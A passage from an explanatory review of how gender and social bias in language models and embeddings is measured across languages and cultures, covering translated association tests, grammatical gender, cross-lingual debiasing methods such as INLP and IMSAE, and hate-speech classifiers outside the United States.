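Borah and colleagues then looked for contrasts that might suit each region better than career and family. They counted gendered words in each text and kept the texts in which one gender's words outnumbered the other's by more than three. A topic-modelling program grouped the texts by subject, and Llama 2, a language model from Meta, labelled the groups. A topic counted as female if its average probability was higher in the female texts than in the male ones. Finally, they paired a female topic with a male topic if the first was about as close to "she" as the second was to "he", with less than 0.01 between the two cosines.

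Some of the resulting pairs resemble familiar stereotypes, such as marriage and Bollywood films in Asia, or recipes and professional wrestling in South America. Others probably reflect whatever the sampled websites happened to cover. For example, one North American pair contrasts reading and fiction with news from Cape Cod, Massachusetts.

The topics vary by region, but the same 52 word pairs separate female from male texts everywhere. These pairs come from Bolukbasi and colleagues and include fraternity–sorority, congressman–congresswoman and Catholic priest–nun. A region where people express gender through other words or institutions would contribute fewer texts, and perhaps unrepresentative ones.

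The team checked the pairs against people's associations by giving a reaction-time test to six volunteers per region, three women and three men. Volunteers pressed one key for female faces and the female topic, and another for male faces and the male topic. Then the keys for the two topics were swapped. Slower answers after the swap suggest that a volunteer associates the topics with the genders as predicted. Among the African volunteers, answers took 0.72 seconds longer after the swap for a pair contrasting dating advice with religion, and 0.27 seconds longer for family and career. Across the regions, volunteers were slower after the swap for every pair except education and reinsurance in North America, where they were faster.

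The volunteers were students and staff at a college campus, and none came from Oceania. Borah and colleagues take the South American result for family and career to confirm the negative score in the embedding, but the average response times were 1.85 and 1.83 seconds. With six people, a difference of 0.02 seconds is no evidence of a reversal, though it would fit a weak or absent association. People were also slower on many of the new pairs, which widens the gaps in seconds. In Europe, the gap was 0.60 seconds for education and music, a new pair, and 0.50 seconds for family and career, an older one. As a share of response time, however, the gap was slightly larger for family and career, at 24% compared with 22%.

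The team also had five language models generate fictional people interested in each topic. The fictional person's gender matched the regional association most often for North America and less often for Africa and Oceania. The models may have learned less about those regions' stereotypes, or the topic pairs for those regions may be less accurate, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

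### How much depends on the choice of words?

WEAT's flower and insect lists are based on responses from American students. Students in Maryland and Illinois had 30 seconds to name as many items as they could in a category, and students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness. In *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) studied what happens when native speakers of other languages write the lists. Volunteers each named 25 flowers, insects, musical instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things common in their own culture. The analysis used 82 sets of lists in nine languages, including 24 in Italian, 24 in German, 10 in Spanish and 5 in American English.

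Different word lists gave widely different scores within a single language. In one English embedding, three of the five American lists gave results compatible with no preference for flowers over insects. Scores from translated American lists fell within the range of scores from lists written by native-speaking volunteers. When España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño took the median over several native lists, the languages looked more alike than they did with one translated list each, so some of the apparent difference between languages had come from the choice of words.

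Using a single list per language can even produce a false explanation. With only the nine standard lists, differences in how much more often pleasant words occurred than unpleasant ones seemed to explain about half of the variation in the flower–insect score, but they accounted for only 0.1% when the 82 native sets were added.

This is a strong reason to distrust any regional comparison that rests on one word list, including the career–family scores for the two Americas. But España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño chose topics on which they expected cultures to agree, and they tested no social groups. Lists of family words or typical female jobs could vary either more or less between speakers. They had only one native set for Arabic, so they could not measure disagreement between Arabic speakers.

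Bias scores depend on technical choices even within English. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) trained several kinds of embedding on the same English Wikipedia text. One test measures whether European American names lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do. The score was 1.16 with GloVe and −0.09, not statistically different from zero, with fastText. Someone comparing a GloVe embedding in one language with a fastText embedding in another could mistake that difference for a cultural one.

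### What goes wrong in translation

Greenwald and colleagues, the psychologists who designed the original human test, chose common words with one clear meaning. Translation can undo both properties. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño point out that the Spanish lists translated "blade", one of the weapons, as *hoja*, which can mean the edge of a knife or a sheet of paper. "Fiddle" and "violin" both became *violín*, which shortened the list of instruments.

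Lauscher and Glavaš translated WEAT into six languages by machine and had native speakers correct the translations. Even then, the scores can be unstable. In Turkish, the maths–arts test gave −0.88, linking women with maths, while the science–arts test gave 1.72, linking men with science. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same embedding, so they don't support any simple statement about gender bias in Turkish. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator can't keep the pronouns in the male and female lists.

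Some tests have no sensible translation. Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, built WEATHub, a version of WEAT for 24 languages, but left out four of the ten original tests. Three of them compare European American with African American names, a contrast with little relevance in most of these languages. The fourth compares the names of older and younger people, a category they considered too vague to carry over. Lauscher and Glavaš had dropped the same four tests because most of the American names were missing from the other languages' vocabularies.

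Borah and colleagues ran the racial name test on text from every region. The scores were 1.29 for North American text, 0.008 for African text and −0.453 for Asian text. A test built on American names can't pick up prejudice against groups that have other names, so these scores don't show that African and Asian text is free of racial prejudice.

For the six remaining tests, WEATHub's annotators corrected the machine translations and added five words of their own per category. The Danish annotator, for example, added chamomile and rose hip to the flowers. Human translations gave larger effects than Google Translate in most cases. In German, however, a gender bias that was significant with Google Translate stopped being significant once the lists included the human translations, the local words and both grammatical forms.

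Mukherjee and colleagues also found results that could be either cultural differences or errors. A Thai model associated insects with pleasant words more strongly than it did flowers, the reverse of what España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño treat as universal. Many Thais eat insects, but the project's Thai annotator described this as ordinary and didn't connect it with liking them. A Tagalog model linked maths with women, and the Tagalog annotator agreed that people in the Philippines tend to do so. One person's agreement is weak evidence, and the project had only one annotator for some languages. Mukherjee and colleagues call WEAT an inconsistent measure because so few of their results reached statistical significance.

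Results also differed between languages within India. A test pairing religion with negative adjectives scored 0.965 in Hindi, in the direction of prejudice against Muslims, but −1.179 in Bengali, in the opposite direction. A test of caste names gave reversed results in both Punjabi and Urdu. A test made for Hindi may therefore need as much checking in Bengali as a test made in America.

### When grammar looks like bias

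In Spanish, French, German, Italian and Polish, every noun has a grammatical gender, including the nouns for things. "Moon" is feminine in Spanish (*luna*) and masculine in German (*Mond*). Because *luna* appears with feminine articles and adjectives, an embedding places it closer to words such as "mother" than it otherwise would.

A simple model shows what this does to an association test. Suppose that grammar shifts the score of every masculine noun by g toward the male words and that of every feminine noun by g toward the female words. If a share f₁ of the science nouns and a share f₂ of the humanities nouns are feminine, the gap between the two lists changes by

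2g(f₂ − f₁)

If three quarters of the science nouns and half of the humanities nouns are feminine, the measured link between men and science drops by g/2, regardless of what speakers believe about women and science. The score also changes if a translator replaces a feminine noun with a masculine synonym.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, tried to remove grammatical gender from the embeddings by repeated deletion, much as iterative nullspace projection does. Their probe, trained on 6,000 inanimate nouns, at first identified grammatical gender more than 96% of the time. After one round of deletion it was still right about 75% of the time, so they continued until it did no better than chance. The table gives the science–humanities scores before and after deletion, next to the scores from reaction-time tests with people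 in the corresponding countries.

| Language | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Before the treatment, Spanish and Polish text appeared to link women with science, although people in Spain and Poland link science with men. The treatment moved every score toward the associations people hold, so grammar had been hiding some of the stereotype. The grammatically feminine Spanish word *fuerza* (strength) went from a strong female lean of 1.0 to about zero.

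The results for Spanish and Polish are less clear. Both scores ended near zero, and of the five treated scores only the German one was statistically significant. A separate check found strong traces of grammatical gender left in the Spanish and Polish results, so the text could have no such stereotype, or the remaining grammatical gender could be hiding it.

In languages with grammatical gender, words for people need a different definition of bias. English has one word, "nurse", and Hard Debias counts any lean toward "she" as bias. Spanish has *enfermero* for a man and *enfermera* for a woman, and each should lean toward its own gender. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) therefore computed a grammatical direction g from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, and a gender direction b from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre*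 (woman and man). Projecting g out of b leaves the part of b that concerns people.

Zhou and colleagues count a Spanish occupation word as biased if its feminine form lies further from the neutral point on one side than its masculine form does on the other. Spanish occupation words did show this asymmetry. The clustering test that Gonen and Goldberg used to find leftover bias doesn't work in Spanish, because masculine and feminine words already cluster for grammatical reasons. The score from Zhou and colleagues therefore measures something real in Spanish, but there is no English counterpart to compare it with.

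### Whole sentences instead of word lists

Newer audits mostly use benchmarks made of sentences or questions, and the quick way to cover another language is to translate the benchmark. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes machine-translating BBQ and comparing GPT-4's bias scores in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. A lower score in Arabic than in English would suggest that the model is fairer in Arabic.

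In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested whether that inference holds. He ran 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages through ten open-weight models. Most items came from BBQ and from StereoSet, an English benchmark of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. A score of 0.5 means the model assigns both versions equal probability. He also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, to see how much scores change when the language stays the same.

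The average was 0.536 in English and lower in all 70 combinations of model and language. In Spanish it was 0.007 lower, no more than the 0.008 difference that rewording alone produced. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili it was 0.026 to 0.030 lower, clearly more than rewording can explain. Bad translations made the drop bigger but did not cause it, since the drop was nearly as large with faithful translations.

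The larger drops still don't show that the models are fairer in Hindi. If two items both score 0.7 in English, and in translation one scores 0.7 and the other 0.3, the average falls to 0.5 even though the model's preferences are just as strong. Kumar found this kind of pattern. The models' preferences on translated items were as strong as in English, with scores just as far from 0.5, but they often differed from the English ones. The correlation between translated and English scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 when items were reworded in English. Random noise doesn't explain this well in Hindi and Spanish, where rewording an item within the language left its score much the same (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82).

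Kumar discarded 37 translations because the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions had become identical, mostly where the target language doesn't mark gender on the pronoun. This particularly affects gender items, so the mix of biases in the test changes with the language.

Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing scores across languages, because the models are all tested on the same items. *EuroGEST* (2025) covers gender stereotypes in 30 languages, and its comparison of 24 models found more stereotyping in larger models. A flaw in the Polish items, for example, would affect every model's Polish score, so it is less likely to create that trend.

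### What averages hide

Careful adaptation avoids some of the faults of translation. The multilingual version of CrowS-Pairs rewrites each sentence for a particular place. One American sentence says a woman won't have nice plants because she "lives in a slum". The German version uses *Plattenbau*, a prefabricated concrete block, and the Argentinian version uses *villa*, which means a slum in Argentina, though the American item uses "villa" for the rich alternative. But a sentence that mentions the Ku Klux Klan had no equivalent outside the United States.

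Ivetta, Maina and Benotti (2025), in *Insights from a Disaggregated Analysis of Kinds of Biases*, ran this dataset on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and counted how often each model found the stereotyped sentence more likely. On average, both models preferred stereotypes in most languages, most strongly in German and American English. The pattern across types of bias differed from place to place. In Argentinian Spanish the highest score was for socioeconomic status, and Chinese had the highest age bias of any language. Scores varied more between types of bias than between languages, so two languages could have similar averages over all nine types but quite different biases.

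Ivetta and colleagues connect these peaks to local conditions, such as Chinese employers' reluctance to hire people over 35. The Argentinian match is imperfect, because poverty ranks only third among the reasons for discrimination in the national survey they cite. Adapting a sentence also sometimes changed which type of bias it tested, so the contents of the categories differ somewhat between languages.

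Bias tests can also start from what local people write. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) collected 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, translating only the search terms. Six models, all from 2023 or 2024, filled blanks in the posts ten times each. Averaged over gender, race and religion, the scores for Spanish (0.315) and German (0.319) were almost the same, but Spanish scored higher for gender (0.310 against 0.285) and German scored higher for race and religion.

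Scores also differed between countries that share a language. Posts from Australian forums averaged 0.279 and Canadian ones 0.220, while Mexican posts averaged 0.329 and Spanish ones 0.301. Gender scored highest in the Australian posts and religion in the Canadian ones. The posts also differ in topic and wording, so Sun does not attribute these gaps to the countries themselves.

These figures measure how consistently a model answers, not how often it follows the stereotype. The score is 0 when a model splits its ten answers evenly and 1 when all ten agree, whether they all follow the stereotype or all contradict it. A model that answered by coin flip would average about 0.246, higher than the Canadian figure. To find out whether a model is more prejudiced about Australians' posts than Canadians', an auditor would have to count how many of its answers about each group followed the stereotype.

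## Does removing bias in one language remove it in another?

Seed words and labelled texts are mostly in English, while many current models handle dozens of languages with a single set of internal numbers. A developer might therefore hope to find the gender direction once, using English data, and delete it for every language. Published results seem to conflict. Some teams report that English debiasing lowers bias scores in Chinese and Thai, and others that it leaves gender in French and Spanish almost untouched. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things.

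### How iterative nullspace projection works

Several of the experiments use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. It needs labeled texts, such as biographies marked as being about a man or a woman, instead of the seed words that Hard Debias needs.

INLP first trains a linear probe to predict gender from a text's vector. The probe's weights form a direction, which INLP deletes from every vector using the same projection as Hard Debias. The resulting vectors all lie in the probe's "nullspace", the set of vectors at right angles to that direction, so the probe can no longer use them to tell men from women. A new probe trained on these vectors can usually still find gender in some other direction. INLP deletes that direction too, and continues until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the more common gender, though a nonlinear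 probe may still do better. The deleted directions together make up the bias subspace, starting with those most useful for predicting gender.

### Gender probes transfer, but erasure does not

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, tested whether gender probes and INLP carry over between languages. They collected short biographies from the web: 255,682 in English, 42,773 in French and 46,931 in Spanish. The French and Spanish biographies are not translations of the English ones. They took the gender labels from names and pronouns, and the vectors from multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia articles in about a hundred languages.

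The probes worked very well across languages. A probe trained on French biographies correctly identified gender in 98.10% of English biographies, and one trained on Spanish did so in 97.29%, compared with 99.27% for one trained on English. Every probe was less accurate on Spanish biographies, but the English-trained probe (84.04%) was nearly as accurate there as the Spanish-trained one (85.97%).

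The team then ran 100 rounds of INLP in each language, removed each resulting subspace from the vectors of all three languages, and measured how accurately gender could still be predicted. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Biographies | Guessing | No erasure | English INLP | French INLP | Spanish INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 71.5 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
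| Spanish | 72.6 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

INLP removed gender information when it was trained and tested on the same language. Training it on English cut the accuracy of English gender prediction from 99.3% to 53.7%, no better than guessing, while training it on Spanish cut that accuracy only to 98.1%. Gonen and colleagues describe the effect across languages as virtually nil, which is a slight exaggeration for Spanish. INLP trained on English removed 2.9 of the 13.1 points by which Spanish gender prediction beat guessing, or about a fifth.

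Within English, erasure slightly reduced the accuracy of predicting a person's profession, from 79.9% to 78.1%. French INLP reduced it from 73.0% to 68.2% in French, and Spanish INLP reduced it from 57.8% to 51.8% in Spanish.

### Shared and language-specific directions

An invented example without any noise shows how both results can be true. Let g be 1 for a biography of a woman and −1 for a biography of a man. Let s, e and f be three directions of length one, at right angles to one another. Suppose that the model represents gender like this:

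English text = g(2s + e)

French text = g(2s + f)

Both languages use s, only English uses e, and only French uses f. A probe trained on English takes the dot product of each text's vector with 2s + e. The result is 5g for an English text and 4g for a French one, where f contributes nothing. The sign is always right, so the English probe identifies gender in French perfectly.

Deleting both directions that English uses, s and e, removes all gender information from English texts but leaves gf in French texts. A new probe trained on French will find f and make no mistakes. Erasure works across languages only if all the directions carry over, while a probe needs only one good direction to do so.

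INLP would delete less than this. Removing the single direction 2s + e makes all the English vectors zero, so INLP can't learn another direction from them. The French vectors become g(0.4s − 0.8e + f), which still includes a little of s.

Gonen and colleagues found this kind of structure in multilingual BERT when they compared the directions that INLP deleted in English with those it deleted in French. The first English and French directions had a cosine of 0.777, close to the 0.8 in the invented example. The cosine was 0.597 for the second pair and 0.453 for the third. Across all pairings of the 100 English and 100 French directions, the average absolute cosine was 0.037. Random directions in multilingual BERT's 768 dimensions would average about 0.029, so most of the pairs are barely more similar than random ones.

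In a second check, the team kept only the gender subspace of the English vectors, deleted the French gender subspace from it, and measured how much variation remained. The variation fell more than when they deleted a random subspace of the same size, but not to zero, so English and French share part of their gender subspaces. The shared directions are the ones that predict gender best.

### Erasing over several languages in turn

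If each language has its own gender directions, an obvious remedy is to use data from several languages. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, IMSAE, in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*. It extends their earlier single-language method, SAL, which deletes the directions that vary most closely with the attribute.

IMSAE goes through a series of language groups, from all the languages together to each one alone. For each group it computes

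Ω = sum of x zᵀ over all texts in the group

where x is a text's vector and z is its label. Ω records how strongly each number in the vectors varies with the label. IMSAE applies its earlier deletions to Ω, uses a standard matrix technique (singular value decomposition) to find the directions in which the remaining link is strongest, and deletes those as well. Then it moves on to the next group.

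The same invented example shows why one pass over the pooled data is not enough. With equal numbers of English and French texts, the pooled direction is the average of 2s + e and 2s + f, which is 2s + (e + f)/2. Deleting it leaves

English text = g(e − f)/2

French text = −g(e − f)/2

The two remainders are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the pooled data and a second pooled pass would find nothing. A probe trained on either language alone could still identify gender perfectly. A further pass on English alone finds the direction e − f and deletes it, which also removes the French remainder because it lies along the same line.

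Bias is harder to remove in a language that is missing from the data. Suppose Spanish text is g(2s + h), where h is at right angles to the other three directions. The vector 2s + h has length 2.24. Erasing with English alone reduces the length to 1.34, and erasing with English and French reduces it to 1.20. Adding more languages removes more of the shared part but does not remove any of h.

Shao and colleagues assume that a few underlying patterns can account for the vectors of every language, and that there are fewer patterns than languages. If so, some combination of other languages might cover h. The assumption is more plausible for Spanish, when there is data in French and Italian, than for a language unlike any in the data.

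### How well IMSAE works

Shao and colleagues judged success by the gap in true positive rates. In the biography task, this is the difference between how often a classifier recognises, say, female surgeons as surgeons and how often it recognises male ones. The table averages their results over English, German and French biographies. The first column gives the gap in percentage points before erasure, and the others show how it changed.

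| Model | Gap before | Target language alone | All languages pooled | IMSAE with target language | One other language | IMSAE without target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21.9 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | −3.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

For Llama and Mistral, one pooled pass did much worse than IMSAE, as the example suggests. But multilingual BERT was the only model for which IMSAE beat erasure using just the target language, although Shao and colleagues write that IMSAE did so for two of the three models. Without data in the target language, the average gap fell by less than one point, from more than twenty.

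The English-trained methods in the same comparison barely reduced the gap in English either. INLP changed the English gap from 15.4 to 15.2 in multilingual BERT, from 13.7 to 13.9 in Llama and from 14.0 to 13.8 in Mistral. SENT-DEBIAS lowered it by at most 0.4 points, and SAL by 0.7 to 1.9. In multilingual BERT, all three methods reduced the German gap more than the English one. Their failures in French therefore can't simply be attributed to the change of language.

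A second experiment used tweets in five languages, labelled for hate speech and for the author's gender, race, age and country. With all five languages, IMSAE lowered the gap in 15 of 18 combinations of language and attribute, while erasure using only the target language lowered it in 12. Without the target language, IMSAE lowered the gap in 11 combinations and raised it in 7. The gap between white and non-white authors in Spanish, for example, fell from 10.2 to 1.0 without any Spanish data, and the age gap in English fell from 9.1 to 0.1 without any English data.

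The tweet results are less reliable than they look. The Portuguese training set has about 800 tweets and the test set at most about 200, so a few tweets can shift the gap by several points. That may be why the Portuguese race gap jumped from 1.0 to 12.3 with all five languages. A gap near zero can also mean that the classifier detects hardly any hate speech from either group. When hateful tweets are rare, missing most of them would barely lower overall accuracy.

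The paper counts five "demographic dimensions", but one of them is reputation on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The task was to predict whether a post was helpful without using its author's reputation. Reputation and the helpfulness label both depend heavily on upvotes, so erasing information about reputation makes helpfulness harder to predict. For Portuguese posts in multilingual BERT, IMSAE with all languages cut the gap from 16.2 to 0.6 but lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 58.5%.

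On these posts, IMSAE cut the Portuguese gap to 1.7 even without Portuguese data, with the same loss of accuracy. Without Russian data, it reduced the Russian gap only from 18.0 to 17.9. Shao and colleagues suggest that Russian's script, case system and word order may be responsible. But societies don't discriminate by forum reputation, so neither result is evidence about social bias.

### Studies in which debiasing did transfer

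Debiasing methods learned in English had some early success in other languages with fixed word vectors. In *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) used translations of 5,000 common words to align the vectors of six languages with English ones, then applied the English debiasing methods. On a translated WEAT measuring how science and art are associated with men and women, one method lowered the Spanish score from 1.16 to 0.41, which was no longer statistically significant. The same method lowered the Turkish score only from 1.72 to 1.41, and the best combination of methods left it at 0.99, still significant. The team suspects that the Turkish vectors were poorly aligned with the English ones.

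German, Italian, Russian and Croatian had no significant bias on this test before debiasing. One method moved the German score to −0.97 and another moved the Italian score to −1.05, both of which indicate a significant link between women and science. Spanish is therefore the only clear success.

The successful method also defined bias differently from Hard Debias. It deletes the difference between science words and art words, whereas Hard Debias deletes the difference between "he" and "she". A clustering algorithm could separate the Spanish science and art words with 99.8% accuracy before the treatment and 60% after it. The method therefore weakened the link between men and science partly by making science words more similar to art words. The damage seems to have been limited to these words, since general word-similarity scores hardly changed in the four languages that had such a test.

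In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) compared five methods of reducing bias in English, French, German and Dutch. They tested multilingual BERT on translated sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs and measured bias as the distance from an ideal score of 50%. SENT-DEBIAS worked best, reducing bias by an average of 13% over all combinations of languages. When applied using English data, it lowered the bias score from 11.11 to 10.00 in French, from 9.33 to 6.57 in German and from 17.66 to 15.14 in Dutch, but raised it from 6.11 to 7.78 in English.

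Reusens and colleagues attribute the English result to overcompensation, meaning that the method pushed a nearly neutral model too far the other way. Small samples may also have contributed. They used three samples of 40 sentence pairs, so a single pair changes a sample's score by 2.5 points, more than the average improvement of 2.1 points outside English. If the distance is calculated for each sample separately, a model that picks at random would average about 6.3, so an English score of 6.11 leaves no room for improvement.

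Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, tried to improve transfer by bringing the representations of different languages closer together before removing bias. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on translated TED talks. It had to use the same 128 numbers to reconstruct the vectors of both a sentence and its translation. Sentences with the same meaning therefore ended up close together, whatever their language. In the invented example, this should make e and f more alike, so that erasing one also erases the other.

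The team ran English INLP on Aya Expanse, a multilingual text generator from Cohere, using the samples from Reusens and colleagues. The scores are again distances from 50%.

| Tested in | No debiasing | Original vectors | Compressed space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
| French | 16.94 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
| German | 11.39 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

INLP on the original vectors did little in any language, including English. In the compressed space it did much better in all four, so only part of the gain can be due to better transfer. Compression alone could blur the model's preferences, and several of the new scores are near the 6.3 expected from random choice, but Peng and colleagues report no scores for vectors compressed and reconstructed without debiasing. However, the method changed results on three ordinary English language tasks by at most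 1.3%, which suggests that the compression did little general damage.

*Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) reports the largest reductions in bias across distant languages. Zhou and Lu used English Wikipedia to compute bias subspaces for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Deleting these subspaces lowered the bias score by 22% in English, 38% in Chinese, 34% in Thai, 24% in Russian and 23% in Indonesian. Two methods that retrain the model on English text lowered it by 10% to 13% in English but by only 3% to 6% in the other languages. Zhou and Lu take the subspace results as a sign that the languages share a bias subspace.

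Zhou and Lu's score, however, averages the size of the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, regardless of which one the model prefers. If every difference shrinks from 2 to 1, the score halves even if the model still prefers the stereotype every time. A model can also get a low score, which counts as less biased, because it doesn't understand the language. Qwen 2.5 scored 12.96 in Thai and 26.40 in Chinese, which it handles very well, and Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension. A 34% reduction in Thai could therefore mean less stereotyping or less sensitivity to any change of wording.

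Further training in one language can also reduce bias in others, but it can make the model worse in other ways. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained four text generators on 95,000 English sentences designed to counter stereotypes. Bias fell in nearly all cases on three translated benchmarks. But the models wrote less often in the language of the prompt, repeated themselves more and did much worse on general knowledge questions.

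Some of the fall in bias may have been a side effect of that damage. In Llama 3.1, bias on English questions fell only for age and gender, two of the three biases that the training text covered. In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, most other biases fell too. A model that has become worse at a language will have weaker preferences of every kind, although the experiment does not establish that this caused the wider fall.

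Neplenbroek and colleagues also looked for features of a language that predict how well training against toxic text transfers from English. Except in the two Aya models, the amount of text available on the web in that language predicted transfer, with moderate correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in absolute value. Similarity to English in grammar or language family did not predict it. They recommend debiasing in the language where people will use the model, especially if that language has little training data.

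### Why the measures disagree

The same erasure can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another. In the invented example, deleting the English direction 2s + e reduces the distance between French texts about men and women from 4.47 to 2.68. A measure based on distance would show a 40% reduction, but a new French probe would still classify every text correctly. Gonen and colleagues used the probe, which is the stricter measure. Results on association tests and sentence comparisons can improve as soon as the largest shared direction is removed.

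The stricter measure is not necessarily better, because gender that a probe can decode is not itself a stereotype. If a biography calls a nurse "she", a translation program needs that information to choose between *infirmier* and *infirmière*, the French words for a male and a female nurse. It is unjust when a program uses gender to decide something else, such as whether the person is a surgeon. Gonen and colleagues say they used INLP to analyse the model, not to debias it. They did not report whether professions became easier or harder to predict for women than for men.

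The gap in true positive rates is a closer measure of unequal treatment. In the biography experiments by Shao and colleagues, this gap started between 22.8 and 27.6 points in German and French. After erasure trained on English, the changes ranged from a 4.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. On this measure, English debiasing had at best a weak effect in the other two languages, but its effect in English was also weak.

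### Is the obstacle language or culture?

The studies by Gonen, Reusens and Peng and their colleagues cover only western European languages. When erasing a bias in English or French doesn't erase it in the other, grammar may be a bigger reason than culture. Countries that share a language, though, may have quite different prejudices.

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, tested models in six Indian languages. They retrained the models on sentences with gendered words and names swapped, so that "his home" also appeared as "her home". Their score, from 0 to 1, is the share of sentence templates for which a model's predictions differ significantly between male and female names. The table shows the results for XLM-RoBERTa.

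| Languages of the retraining text | Score in English | Average in six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| The tested language | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| The tested language and English | – | 0.78 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that debiasing transfers poorly from English to languages without a Western context, and that culturally similar languages help one another. But retraining in the tested Indian language alone did no better on average than retraining in English, so distance from English cannot be the whole problem. The mixture of six languages scored better, but its advantage could come from including the tested language or from containing more text in total, rather than from cultural similarity.

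The English text was about India. The team had chosen 20,000 Wikipedia sentences with keywords for topics such as Indian food, places and religions, and had added Indian first names to the list of words to swap. If English text about India reduces bias much more in English than in Hindi or Tamil, the language itself is probably part of the obstacle. The method also matters. Self-Debias, the most consistent method in the English comparison by Meade and colleagues, raised the average score of IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, from 0.83 to about 0.90.

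Different starting levels of bias make such comparisons even harder. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), a model trained to unlearn stereotypes in English gave fewer stereotyped answers in every language tested. But the model was more biased in some languages than in others before this training, so a larger drop in one language may partly reflect a higher starting point.

Most of the favourable studies also tested the wrong stereotypes for a question about culture. Reusens, Peng, Neplenbroek and their colleagues, as well as Zhou and Lu, all used translations of CrowS-Pairs, which covers American stereotypes. A lower score in Thai means at best that English debiasing weakened those stereotypes in Thai, and the prejudices of Thai speakers could be unchanged. *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021) took a more local approach for three Indian languages, including adjectives known to be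 gender-biased in many of them.

None of these experiments kept the language the same and changed only the culture. Researchers could do this by computing a bias subspace from American English, removing it from a model, and testing the model in English on stereotypes collected from writers in the United States, India and Nigeria. If bias decreased only on the American items, grammar and translation could not explain the difference.

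## Do classifiers of hateful or biased text work in other countries?

A classifier of hateful or stereotyped text can make more mistakes abroad because its training data lacks local words, because it misreads a dialect, or because people there judge the same text differently. Only the last is a disagreement about what counts as hateful. If the training data lacks a Nigerian slur, for example, adding labelled examples of it can fill the gap.

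Most labelled examples come from a few places. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, 39% of them in English. Most of the English tweets whose authors they could locate (only about 8% of all the English posts) came from the United States and Britain. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were heavily underrepresented relative to their numbers of English speakers.

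None of the English datasets reported the origin of both the texts and the raters. The two can differ, so a dataset of American posts may not contain American judgments. For one widely used collection of about 100,000 English tweets, 48% of the crowd workers were from Venezuela.

### Detection is poor in the United States too

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well classifiers work on ordinary social media. They took all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, and randomly sampled 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where users write mainly in English. Three raters labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following the same detailed guidelines everywhere. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

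The table shows average precision in per cent, which summarises the share of flagged tweets that are hateful across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100, and one that ranks tweets at random scores about the percentage of tweets that are hateful. Perspective API is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity and related attributes, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small general-purpose language model.

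| Country | Hateful tweets | Perspective API | Best open classifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| India | 1.7% | 42.9 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6 | 30.9 | 2.6 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1 | – | 1.5 |

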